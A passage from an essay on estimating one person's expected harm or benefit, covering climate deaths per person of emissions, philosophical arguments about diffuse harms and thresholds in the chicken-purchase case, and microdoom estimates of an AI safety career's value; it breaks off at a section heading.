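The difference is so large because the figure is net of the lives saved from cold. As an invented example, suppose that in a mildly warmer world, a certain amount of extra CO2 causes 100 deaths from heat and prevents 90 from cold, a net toll of 10. In a much hotter world, the same CO2 might cause 180 deaths from heat and prevent only 50 from cold, a net toll of 130. Deaths from heat have less than doubled, but the net toll is 13 times as high. ProPublica reports that over the next few decades, fewer deaths from cold may almost entirely offset the extra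 deaths from heat. In the second half of the century, the extra deaths from heat are likely to far exceed the deaths from cold prevented.

The Climate Impact Lab's results also vary with emissions, though less. *Ten Million a Year* (London Review of Books, 2021) reports that the lab projected 73 deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the century in a very high-emissions scenario, and fewer than 20 in a more plausible one. Carleton and colleagues find that the dollar value of the deaths from one more tonne falls only by about half, from $36.6 under high emissions to $17.1 under moderate ones.

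If Broome's two cases match these scenarios, as seems likely, his estimate changes far more than the lab's dollar value does. Part of the difference may come from how the lab values deaths. Bressler notes that an earlier version of the study gave a cost of $38.1 a tonne, which rose to $149 when deaths everywhere counted equally. The dollar figures therefore reflect little of the change in deaths in poor countries, where most of the change in mortality happens. Broome's method is also crude, which may explain some of the difference, so the size of his gap between six or seven years and half a year is less certain than the direction of the effect.

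An American deciding whether to cut her emissions does not know which of these worlds she will contribute to. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a very weak response and an 80% chance of a moderately strong one, her expected harm is:

0.2 × 6.5 years + 0.8 × 0.5 years = 1.7 years of life

More than three-quarters of the expected harm comes from the less likely scenario, so an estimate that uses only the most likely one can understate the harm considerably.

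Broome thinks there is a small chance that climate change will destroy civilisation or even the human species. He says that estimates of the social cost of carbon leave out this risk because economists have no adequate way to value it. His estimate of lost life starts from one of those estimates, so it also leaves out the risk, as do both of Bressler's models.

### How long the deaths continue

The number of deaths also depends on how long warming keeps killing people. Broome expects the deaths to tail off well before the end of Nolt's thousand years, if warming eventually stops. People already live from the tropics to the polar regions, and death rates rise mainly when temperatures depart from what is normal for a place. He argues that higher temperatures will no longer kill people who have adapted to them as the new normal.

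Bressler's 2025 results partly support this. Annual deaths from a pulse of emissions peak in 2041 and then decline if rising incomes make people less vulnerable, but otherwise keep growing until 2166.

Adaptation also has physical limits. In theory, nobody can survive for long at a wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) of 35°C or more, because sweating no longer cools the body. Bressler cites laboratory tests that put the real limit at 31°C or lower. Under high emissions, some regions may exceed this limit for part of the year, and people there would need artificial cooling to survive. Broome's argument is therefore stronger if warming settles at 2 or 3°C than if it reaches 4°C or more, and stronger for people who can afford air conditioning.

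### Comparing the four climate estimates

| Estimate | Method | What it counts | Time span | Result for one American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt (2011) | Average share | People who suffer or die, from any cause | 1,000 years | 1 to 2 people |
| Parncutt's 1,000-ton rule (2019) | Average share | Early deaths from any cause | 1 to 2 centuries | 0.35 deaths (0.12 to 1.2) |
| Bressler (2021) | Marginal | Early deaths from heat, minus lives saved from cold | 2020 to 2100 | 0.29 deaths (−0.22 to 0.86), or 0.14 with strong climate policy |
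| Bressler (2025 revision) | Marginal | The same | 2025 to 2300 | 0.17 deaths, or 0.50 if rising incomes give no protection |
| Broome (2021) | Marginal | Years of life lost to changes in temperature | Probably to 2300, as in the study he used | 6 to 7 years, or about 0.5 with a moderately strong response |

Nolt's result is the highest mainly because he includes people who suffer without dying. Broome's is hard to compare with the others because the number of deaths depends on how much life each victim loses. If each lost ten years on average, his American would cause 0.6 or 0.7 deaths in the weak-response case and 0.05 in the other case. Parncutt's guess of 30 to 40 years per victim would divide those figures by three or four.

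The marginal estimates in the table are mostly lower than the average shares because they count fewer causes of death and, in Bressler's first paper, fewer years. Otherwise they should be higher, since each additional tonne of emissions does more harm than the last. Bressler and Broome relied on measured effects of temperature, while Nolt and Parncutt tried to include hunger, disease and war and had to guess the total.

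The largest uncertainty is probably how many people climate change will kill through hunger, disease and war. Bressler's 2025 figures imply a full toll of about 0.2 to 0.7 deaths per American if changes in temperature account for three-quarters of climate deaths, and 0.5 to 1.5 if they account for only a third. The toll would be much below a tenth of a death only if these other causes killed few people and either climate policy was strong or adaptation succeeded. It would be well above one only if hunger, disease and war killed several times as many people as heat does.

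## One Sunday drive: is the harm too diffuse to count?

Some philosophers accept that humanity's emissions kill people but deny that one person's do. Their standard example is someone driving a petrol-hungry SUV on a sunny Sunday afternoon just for fun, which emits far less than a person does over a lifetime. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) used this case to argue that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to cut their emissions. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river already in flood.

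A 25-mile drive of this kind emits about 14 kg of CO2, so an average American's lifetime emissions equal about 90,000 such drives. At the lower of Bressler's 2025 rates, one drive causes about 0.000002 of a death, or one death for every 520,000 drives. At Broome's figure of four hours of life lost per tonne, one drive shortens other people's lives by a little over three minutes in total.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defended the driver again in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, arguing that morality does not forbid emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas just for enjoyment. They allow that staying at home may be "optimal or virtuous", in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *JoyGuzzling* (2018). But they think anyone who wants to show that it is required must deal with the "fiendish complexity" of the causes linking one act of emitting to storms and slower harms. Their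 arguments matter here only where they challenge the harm itself.

People who call the harm too diffuse may mean that nobody could notice it, that nobody could trace a death to it, or that it makes no difference at all. Only the last of these would make the expected harm zero.

### Effects too small to notice

The warming from one drive is too small for any thermometer to detect or any person to feel, but many imperceptible effects can add up to a perceptible one. A kitchen scale that shows whole grams reads zero with one grain of rice on it because the grain is too light to register. With a thousand grains it reads about 20, and each grain weighs the same as it would alone.

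Harms that consist of feelings are harder to treat this way. If someone's pain increases too slightly for her to notice, it is unclear whether she is worse off. *Re-defining Sustainability* describes a related challenge from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who argues that expected consequences cannot explain why we have reason to avoid an act if there is no precise fact about whether its outcome is harmful.

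This problem mostly doesn't apply to deaths. As Cullity points out, deaths come in whole numbers, so they cannot rise smoothly with every molecule of CO2. Some also happen because a warmer world has additional storms and epidemics, not just slightly worse versions of the same ones. Even gradual harms are a little uneven. One person's annual emissions are about one two-billionth of the world's, but they do not make everyone who fetches water walk one two-billionth further.

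The drive's effect, like that of a lifetime's emissions, is therefore better described as a very small chance of a full-sized harm.

### Deaths that nobody can trace

*Climate change and individual responsibility* (Blog of the APA, 2016) illustrates the tracing objection with someone who is seriously injured 35 years from now in a flood that climate change has made worse. On the post's account, an emitter is causally responsible for the injury only if her emissions were both necessary and sufficient for it, and nobody can say that the flood would not have happened without her.

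This test is too strict even for ordinary causes. A dropped match is not sufficient for a forest fire, which also needs dry wood and oxygen. More importantly, estimating how many people die does not require knowing who they are. Cullity mentions London's Great Smog of 1952, which researchers now think caused 12,000 extra deaths. Nobody could match a victim to a chimney, but researchers can estimate the total by comparing the number of people who died with the number who normally would have. If two million fireplaces had contributed equally, each one's share would have been 0.006 of a death.

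One drive is harder to assess than the smog because its effect on the death toll is far too small to observe. This also makes it hard to show that the drive is harmless. In *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, Mintz-Woo (2019) asks on what grounds anyone can claim that individuals do not cause climate harms. If the causes are too complex for anyone to connect the drive to a death, nobody can rule one out either.

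### Broome's argument from the weather

Someone could accept all of this and still think that climate change would be exactly as bad if the driver stayed at home. In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) calls people with such views "individual denialists" and replies that a person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. In *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Bakshi (2023) reconstructs Broome's argument in detail before criticising it.

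The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state can grow into large ones. Broome therefore expects a single drive to make the world's weather entirely different within a few decades from what it would have been. Typhoons would form at different times and places, and cholera would break out among different people, so the drive would cause some deaths and prevent others. For this reason, Broome puts the chance that the drive does neither harm nor good at literally zero. He thinks it is about as likely to do good as harm.

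The drive also adds CO2, which warms the world slightly and makes dangerous weather more common on average, so the drive's expected effect is harmful. Broome measures this expected harm with the social cost of carbon.

These two effects differ enormously in size. Suppose, for illustration, that rearranging the weather typically raises or lowers the eventual number of early deaths by 10,000, with either direction equally likely. The added CO2 raises the average by 0.000002 of a death. The chance that the drive increases early deaths would then exceed 50% by less than one in ten billion. Detecting this increase by simulating pairs of worlds, with and without the drive, would take more than ten billion billion pairs.

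Sensitivity to small disturbances therefore does not increase the expected number of deaths. It means the drive almost certainly affects who dies, but nearly all of this effect averages out to zero. Any remaining expected harm comes from the warming.

Chaos does help with estimation in a less obvious way. Suppose a river floods a town whenever it rises above five metres. If a driver could predict the river's level decades ahead, she might learn that her drive would make no difference to any flood. Chaos makes such predictions impossible, so she cannot find out whether her drive is harmless. She can only say that a slightly warmer climate slightly changes the chance of a flood.

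### Breathing, offsetting and large pulses

Bakshi's main objection is that Broome's argument proves too much. People breathe out about a kilogram of CO2 a day, and every breath disturbs the air. He argues that, by the same reasoning, people ought to skip a breath whenever they safely can. Staying at home disturbs the air too, so the driver seems to do expected harm whichever option she chooses.

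The distinction between disturbance and warming answers most of this. The carbon in a breath comes from food, and originally from plants that recently took it out of the air. Breathing therefore adds roughly nothing to the carbon in the atmosphere, although it changes the weather as much as anything else does. Bakshi considers this reply and says Broome cannot use it, because Broome cares only whether an act has expected harm. But the source of the carbon affects whether breathing has any. Staying at home also changes the weather, but it doesn't add the 14 kg from the SUV's exhaust.

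Bakshi sees a similar conflict with Broome's support for offsetting, in which a person pays to remove or avoid as much CO2 as she emits. Offsetting cannot undo the disturbance to the weather, and it creates new disturbances. But if it cancels the emissions, it also cancels the expected warming and the harm expected from it.

His complaint about the social cost of carbon is more serious. Economists calculate it by modelling emissions far larger than those from a single drive. One widely used model, PAGE, compares two futures that differ by a billion tonnes of carbon, emitted as CO2, and divides the difference in damage by a billion. Someone who denies that individuals do harm can accept the estimated damage from the billion tonnes but reject dividing it to get the harm from each tonne.

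A large pulse is useful because its effect stands out from random changes in the weather. At the lower of Bressler's 2025 rates, a billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to about 260 billion drives, causes about 500,000 deaths. If the drives were added one at a time and none raised the expected number of deaths, the total would not rise either, so some of them must raise it. A driver who thinks hers doesn't needs a reason to believe it differs from the others.

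Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that climate change may be an emergent property, one that belongs to the accumulated gas as a whole and not to its individual molecules. Even if they are right, each drive could still do harm. A traffic jam is a property of many cars together, but it usually gets longer when another car joins.

### Cullity's alternative pictures

Cullity, writing in the same issue of *The Monist*, is less certain than Broome that every drive changes the world's weather. He cites evidence that the effects of individual actions can grow to the scale of harmful storms but normally do not. If that is right, Broome is too confident in putting the chance of no effect at zero.

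Cullity considers three ways harm might depend on emissions. It might increase smoothly, which he rules out. It might increase in steps, so that most emissions change nothing and a few trigger an extra storm or epidemic. Or it might jump up and down unpredictably, as Broome's account implies, with more jumps up than down. If harm increases in steps, the driver probably harms nobody, but she still has a small chance of triggering a step. Her drive has an expected harm whether harm increases in steps or jumps unpredictably, so Cullity does not think he needs to decide between the two.

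Other people's emissions add to the driver's rather than replacing them, so the drive leaves the final total 14 kg higher even if somebody else's exhaust would have triggered the same storm a moment later. Cullity answers the objection that this addition makes no difference by comparing a world that peaks at 2°C of warming with one that peaks at 5°C. Getting from one to the other a billionth of a degree at a time takes three billion increases. If none of them caused any additional harm, a 5°C world would be no worse than a 2°C world.

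This shows that some increases do harm, but not that every increase has the same expected harm. To assign one drive a proportional share of the total harm, Cullity also has to assume that every drive is equally likely to trigger a step.

### Why warming is nearly proportional to emissions

The physical case for counting harm in proportion to emissions is strongest for the link between CO2 and temperature. Long-term warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted, partly because two effects roughly cancel. Each additional tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of the CO2 as the total grows.

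The slope is about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of CO2. The range behind Parncutt's 1,000-ton rule corresponds to 0.27 to 0.55°C on this scale. Multiplying the slope by different amounts of CO2 gives:

| Source of emissions | CO2 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| One 25-mile drive | 14 kg | 0.000000000000006°C |
| An average American's lifetime | 1,270 tonnes | 0.0000000006°C |
| A large gas project | 876 million tonnes | 0.00039°C |

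Nobody has measured the slope at the scale of a single drive. The top row assumes that the straight line seen for billions of tonnes also describes the average effect of a few kilograms. The relation is specific to CO2, because methane and other gases trap different amounts of heat and stay in the air for different lengths of time. Broome notes in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* that emitting a tonne earlier makes little difference to how warm the world eventually gets but changes when that warming arrives.

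Harm is less closely proportional to emissions than warming is. Broome, in *A Reply To My Critics*, describes harm as roughly proportional to cumulative emissions, but Cullity thinks harm is less linear in warming than warming is in emissions. Bressler's steepening curve supports Cullity. For one person, though, the steepening affects the size of the estimate more than the method. The curve is practically straight over half a billionth of a degree, so 90,000 drives do about 90,000 times as much expected harm as one.

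### One gas project in Australia

Energy companies make the same objections about far larger quantities of CO2. Woodside's Scarborough project will extract gas off the coast of Western Australia. In HVAC&R News' *New modelling predicts heat deaths from fossil fuel projects*, the climate scientist Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick says the developers claim that nobody can link the project to any particular climate impact, because its emissions are negligible beside the world's. This combines two objections, that the effect is small and that it can't be traced, but either can be true without the other.

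Perkins-Kirkpatrick and other researchers tested the claim in the journal *npj Climate Action*. According to Particle.news' *Study Quantifies Scarborough Gas Project's Warming and Human Toll*, they estimated the Scarborough gas project's lifetime emissions at 876 million tonnes of CO2 and used the near-linear relation to calculate that these would cause 0.00039°C of warming. *For the first time, we linked a new fossil fuel project* (Perkins-Kirkpatrick, King and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would cause 484 additional heat-related deaths in Europe alone this century. The study also gives a figure of 118 additional deaths in Europe, which appears to be the net figure after subtracting lives saved by milder winters.

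These numbers are low compared with Bressler's. At the lower of his 2025 rates, 876 million tonnes of CO2 would cause about 120,000 deaths worldwide by 2300. Europe's 2% share is about 2,400, of which perhaps half, or 1,200, would happen this century. That is about ten times the study's net toll for Europe. Some of the gap may come from timing, because Scarborough will emit its CO2 over many years, leaving less time for deaths before 2100. But the two estimates still differ considerably, and we can't infer much from either European estimate about South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where Bressler expects most deaths.

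The study's other results cover the whole world. ANU's *New WA fossil fuel site will have major impact on people* reports that Scarborough would expose 516,000 more people to unprecedented heat and leave 356,000 more outside the range of climates in which human societies have usually lived. The project will emit as much as about 690,000 average Americans do in their lifetimes, so each American's proportional share is about 0.7 of a person exposed and 0.5 of a person pushed outside the range. These figures do not measure deaths. If half the people outside the range die early, as Pearce and Parncutt assume without support, an American's share would be 0.26 of a death.

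The study estimates the consequences of the Scarborough gas project by applying an average relation between CO2 and warming. It does not trace any death to a particular molecule of the project's gas, or test whether harm is proportional to emissions at this scale. Researchers could apply the same method and assumptions to one American or one drive, and would get a smaller estimate.

### From one drive to a lifetime

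Cullity calculates a lifetime's harm by projecting an estimate of climate deaths in 2010 forward to a world 1.8°C warmer than before industrialisation. He gets 540,000 deaths a year, or 540 million over a thousand years. One two-billionth of that is about a quarter of a death. To this he adds 290 other serious effects, such as losing a livelihood or needing emergency aid.

Cullity deliberately ignores the chance that future generations will remove the CO2 from the air. He argues that someone who creates a threat cannot be excused because others may avert it. That is a reasonable way to judge the person, but an estimate of expected deaths has to include the chance that others will avert the threat. If there is an even chance that people will remove the CO2 after 200 years, his estimate falls from 0.27 of a death to about 0.16.

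A lifetime figure also depends less on what the person would otherwise have done. If the Sunday driver had stayed home, she might have turned the heating on or taken a longer trip the following weekend, so skipping the drive might have saved less than 14 kg. National emissions records include the drives and heated afternoons that people chose, so a lifetime average does not require guessing about each one. But it does not show how much of the total a person could have avoided.

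The other advantage is that the probabilities are large enough to take seriously. If each death from emissions is a separate event, 0.17 expected deaths means about a one-in-six chance of causing at least one, compared with one in 520,000 for a drive. Some philosophers favour probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some small cutoff as zero. A cutoff of one in 100,000 would exclude the drive's harm but still count the lifetime's. But a lifetime's emissions equal those of 90,000 drives, and applying the cutoff to each drive separately would exclude their combined harm too. The result would then depend on whether someone assessed the emissions one drive at a time or all together, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

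## Buying one chicken: when the average share misleads

Cullity's proportional share works only if every drive is equally likely to trigger a step in the harm. Philosophers have examined this assumption most closely in the case of buying a chicken at a supermarket. That chicken is already dead, so buying it can affect only chickens that farms have yet to raise. Farms don't track individual sales, but they raise more chickens when people buy more.

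### One chance in 25

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Each time he has sold 25, he orders another crate, and the farm kills 25 more birds and hatches 25 more eggs. The other 24 sales in each cycle trigger nothing. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of her purchase is:

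1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate cancels out. If the butcher ordered 144 chickens at a time, the customer would have a 1 in 144 chance of triggering an order for 144, which is an expected effect of one chicken. She can therefore estimate her effect without knowing how the shop works.

Kagan corrects this version's suggestion that only the 25th buyer matters. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on how many people buy a chicken that day. If exactly 25 do, every purchase is pivotal, meaning that the order would not have gone out without it. If 67 do, nobody's purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered the same two crates for 66. Even the 50th buyer, who triggered the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have triggered it instead.

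The answer is still one chicken, provided that the day's total is equally likely to leave any remainder from 0 to 24 when divided by 25.

### Parfit's mistakes

Kagan's argument grew out of "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two of the mistakes are ignoring small chances and ignoring small effects.

Parfit used voting as an example of a small chance. Suppose a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would improve 100 million lives. On average, the vote improves ten lives, a benefit that someone who rounds the chance down to zero would ignore.

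A small effect can matter for a similar reason, if enough people feel it or enough other people add to it. Parfit thought modern life had made such effects common, since each person can now slightly affect millions of others. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore these effects but questioned Parfit's main arguments for this, including his claim that pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice.

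Parfit also rejected the average share as a measure of what one person does. Kagan repeats the point with an example in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If one rescuer had left to save somebody else, the other four would still have saved all 25. But each rescuer's share is five lives, so a rescuer who relied on her share would stay and let the other person die.

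The rescue is a case of overdetermination, in which more people contribute than the outcome needs. If 1,000 people contribute to a harm that needs only 600, each person's average share is a thousandth of the harm, but their marginal effect is zero because at least 401 people would have to stop to prevent it. Kagan's calculation for the chicken matches the average share only because the buyer does not know whether her purchase is surplus.

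### A buyer who knows more

Suppose a customer has seen the shop's records and knows that other customers will have bought between 10 and 20 chickens since the last order. Her purchase raises the total to between 11 and 21. The butcher orders again when the total reaches 25, so her purchase doesn't trigger an order and its expected effect is zero.

Other information could raise the estimate instead:

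| Other sales since the last order | Chance of triggering a crate | Expected chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 24, equally likely | 1 in 25 | 1 |
| Between 10 and 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 20 to 24, equally likely | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| Exactly 24 | 1 | 25 |

Kagan accepts this. He imagines that the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone him and prove that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. He then knows that his purchase will do no harm. But he thinks such calls are rare, and that buyers normally know nothing about their place in the cycle.

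### Budolfson's T-shirts

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) argues that people often do know something of this kind. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and offloads the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next.

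Crossing the threshold would add 5,000 T-shirts, so one purchase would add one T-shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it. But sales never come near the threshold of 18,000. Even if they followed a bell curve around 15,000 and fell outside Richard's usual range one month in 20, the chance that one purchase would push them over the threshold would be about one in 41 billion. One purchase would then add about 0.0000001 of a T-shirt on average, although Richard prints about 1.3 for each one he sells.

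The gap between Richard's usual sales and 18,000 is a buffer, which absorbs changes in demand before they reach production. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have buffers at every stage. For example, supermarkets and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budgets allow, and some cope with bad years by feeding the animals less. If one shopper somehow changed the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would raise almost exactly as many as before.

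He makes the same argument about electricity. When someone switches off the lights at home, the voltage in the neighbourhood changes too little for power companies to measure, so he expects essentially no effect on how much they generate.

He argues more generally that not knowing how many people will act does not justify assuming a 1 in n chance of being pivotal. The chance depends heavily on how far the total is likely to be from a threshold, and people may have good evidence about that. He is right, so nobody can establish a per-person estimate by arithmetic alone. Whether real buffers make one purchase harmless is a separate question, which depends on evidence about markets.

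### How much do real buffers absorb?

Brian Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020) replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. A purchase is then less likely to cross a threshold but has a larger effect if it does. Ranchers may ignore a small fall in profits this year, for example, but lower profits leave them less to invest next year and may persuade a few to stop raising cattle.

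Hedden accepts Budolfson's verdict on the T-shirts, but he points out that the buyer in that example knows how many shirts Richard sells and where the threshold is. Shoppers know neither number for chickens, and he doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds for long-run production. A buyer who knew neither number could still have almost no expected effect if producers set their thresholds far from actual demand, as Richard seems to. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in an industry with many independent producers.

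A newer reply starts from how markets behave. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The increase is smaller than a million because the extra demand would push up the price, and other people would then buy less.

If those million purchases happen one after another, their separate effects must add up to 760,000 chickens, an average of 0.76 each. One purchase could have a much smaller expected effect only if it were unusual, which Isaacs and colleagues consider unlikely for an ordinary purchase. Spread over a week, a million extra sales come to fewer than three per supermarket, hardly enough to move every shop from a point in its cycle where one more sale is unlikely to matter to a point where it probably would.

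Their other argument allows production to respond to demand in jumps of any size, as long as buyers are unsure of the total. Americans eat between nine and ten billion chickens a year, and nobody can predict the number to within a few million. A buyer therefore can't tell how close her purchase is to triggering a jump, and averaging over the possibilities brings its expected effect close to the large-scale average. They calculate that even if the total has a standard deviation of only ten million chickens, one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken on average.

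They also show that waste doesn't always stop a purchase from having an effect. Suppose one shop orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and another always orders 1,000 more and throws away the surplus. If sales rise by one, both shops increase their next order by the same amount. Richard's customers, by contrast, have no effect because he prints the same number whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000.

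It also doesn't help Budolfson's argument if news of a purchase often fails to reach the farm. Suppose only one in ten of the orders that shops send to a wholesaler arrives. That would cut the expected effect of one purchase by 90%, but it would cut the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. Since large changes in demand do change production, such losses cannot be enormous. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes a related point about buffers, which is that the strongest arguments that one person's abstaining is futile tend to imply that a group's would be too.

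These replies do not rule out special cases. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million chicken sandwiches. Its sales have stayed within that range for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even in this case, buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, adds more than 0.08 of a chicken to the chain's expected order. A longer record of steady sales would lower this figure. For chickens in general, though, the evidence supports a marginal effect somewhat below the average, and probably not thousands of times below it.

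### Harms without a sharp threshold

All of this assumes that harm must increase at some point as more people contribute. Julia Nefsky challenged that assumption in a 2011 reply to Kagan. The dispute concerns Parfit's harmless torturers, a case Kagan adapts. A victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch increases the current by too little for him to feel, so it seems that nobody makes his pain worse, yet all 1,000 together cause agony.

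Kagan argues that this case is impossible. If someone asked the victim at each setting whether he was in pain, he would say no with every switch off and yes with every switch on. His answer must therefore change at some switch, and that switch makes a difference he can feel.

Nefsky objected that this dismisses a puzzle called the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing all of them does. If "in pain" is vague in the same way as "heap", there may be no switch that takes the victim from no pain to pain, so no single act would be pivotal.

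Hedden answers by asking how much pain the victim is in, instead of whether he is in pain. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be just as painful as the first. It isn't, so at least one switch must add some pain, even if the victim can't tell which. Two rods can differ in length by less than anyone can see, and two pains may differ by less than anyone can feel.

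Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He accepts that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but says that the main theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of this kind. Expected harm requires only that a threshold exists, even if it is impossible to say where.

With pain, two outcomes may still be so hard to compare that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Hedden thinks such cases need a further rule for making decisions. This problem doesn't arise with counts of deaths, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

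In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky says that any adequate account has to show how one person's choice can influence the outcome. She is not arguing that individual choices are pointless.

### A test for per-person estimates

Three questions help to show whether an average share is a good guide to one person's marginal effect:

1. Does the harm rise smoothly as people contribute more, or does it jump?
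2. If it jumps, how uncertain is the distance to the next jump?
3. Is there a buffer that absorbs additional contributions?

If harm rises smoothly, the marginal effect depends on how steeply it rises at the current total. If harm jumps, the marginal effect is the chance that one contribution triggers the jump multiplied by the size of the jump. A buffer can reduce that chance almost to zero, but only if there is good reason to think the total will stay within it.

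Most of the harm from CO2 probably rises fairly smoothly with emissions. Warming is nearly proportional to total emissions, and billions of people differ in how much heat they can survive, so slightly more warming pushes a few more of them past their limits. Some harms could come suddenly, for example if an ice sheet collapsed, but nobody knows exactly where the thresholds for these harms lie or how warm the world will get. Hedden contrasts this with elections, where voters know roughly from polls how close the result will be.

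An invented example shows the effect of that uncertainty. Suppose warming will peak somewhere within a half-degree range, and that crossing a threshold in the same range would kill 100 million people. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. An average American's lifetime emissions add about 0.0000000006°C, so the chance that they push warming past the threshold is a little over one in a billion, and the expected harm is about 0.12 of a death. If there were also a 50% chance that warming would pass the whole range whatever she did, her emissions would make no difference in that case, and her expected harm would fall to about 0.06 of a death.

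Some towns have local buffers against climate change, such as a sea wall with a metre to spare, which protects against a slightly higher flood. But towns have different margins, and some will be close to their limits at any level of warming. The world's exposure to floods is therefore more like a million separate shops than like Richard's T-shirt business. A binding cap on total emissions would be a more effective buffer, because if a government issues a fixed number of permits, a person who emits less may only leave a permit for somebody else to use.

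Without such a cap, the average share is a reasonable first estimate for CO2, though it will be too low if each degree of warming does more harm than the last. As in the chicken market, when one person buys less petrol, its price falls very slightly and other people buy a little more, so total emissions fall by less than hers do. Nolt, Parncutt, Bressler and Broome all estimate the harm done by a given amount of emissions without accounting for this response, so their figures may overstate how many deaths a person would prevent by using less fuel.

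## One AI safety career, measured in microdooms

Most per-person estimates for AI concern people trying to prevent a catastrophe by working on AI safety, a field that includes policy, advocacy, and technical research on keeping AI systems under control. Some people in the field have estimated how much one more person lowers the risk, usually to help others choose a career.

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one saves 8,200 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, or 4,100 if it would kill half of them. The conversions below assume that everyone would die.

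### A model with diminishing returns

An early model starts with 350 people working on AI safety and an ideal workforce of 100,000. It assumes that growing the workforce from nothing to the ideal size would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. It also assumes that the benefit rises with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling helps about equally. Under these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms, which saves about 400,000 lives in expectation.

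The following formula reproduces that result, with R(n) as the reduction in risk that n people achieve:

R(n) = 0.2 × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

With 350 people, the reduction is 10.181 percentage points. With 351, it is 10.186, a difference of 49 microdooms. Dividing the 10.181 points among the 350 people gives an average share of 291 microdooms, or 2.4 million expected lives each, which is about six times the marginal effect. For emissions, the average share is probably smaller than the marginal effect.

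The formula implies that the first person ever to work on AI safety lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, saving nearly 100 million lives in expectation, which few people would believe of anyone. The average share depends on this implausible early part of the curve. The marginal effect is somewhat easier to defend because it depends only on how steep the curve is near 350 people, although nobody has measured that steepness either.

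The size of the ideal workforce has little effect on the estimate. If the ideal workforce were 10 million people instead of 100,000, one more career would avert 35 microdooms instead of 49. The possible reduction in risk matters much more, because the estimate is proportional to it. A 20-point reduction is possible only if the risk would be at least 20% without any safety work. Someone who thinks that risk would be 10% has to lower the estimate from 49 microdooms to 25 or fewer, and someone who thinks it would be 1% has to lower it to about 2.5.

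A simpler version replaces the logarithm with a straight line and assumes that the risk falls by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000. Each additional person then averts about 10 microdooms. According to the early modelling, one more safety worker averts at least one microdoom on any of its assumptions, but even the logarithmic formula gives less than that once the field has more than about 17,000 people.

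### Dividing by the headcount

Another early estimate of a safety career used the average share directly. For futures in which AI systems would by default pursue goals that people did not intend, the estimate assumed a 10% chance that alignment researchers as a group would avert the resulting disaster. It divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each one's share would be 100 microdooms in those futures, and less overall because those futures might not happen.

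A critic pointed out that this overstates what one more researcher would add. If 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than a 5% chance, since they would work on the most promising problems first.

Suppose the first 500 researchers alone would have an 8% chance of averting doom. The second 500 then add only 2 percentage points, an average of 40 microdooms each, and the thousandth researcher adds less than that. If every doubling of the field adds the same 2 points, the next researcher averts about 29 microdooms. If each newcomer instead contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before, the next researcher averts about 18. The criticism was accepted, and a correction of this second kind was added to the estimate. To apply it, users estimate how much worse off the world would be with half as many researchers.

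The critic suggested modelling the benefit per doubling, and considered a cut of 5 to 10% of the remaining risk each time. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, that is 1 to 2 percentage points. The logarithmic model gives a similar figure of 1.2 points per doubling, but this rough agreement is weak evidence because both figures are guesses.

Diminishing returns are an assumption. A brilliant researcher might achieve little alone and a great deal with a hundred colleagues, so the hundredth person to join could add more than the average. Some safety measures may also work only once a whole team has finished them. It is therefore hard to guess in advance how much one more researcher would add, and the amount could be larger at some team sizes than at others.

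### When a few people have most of the impact

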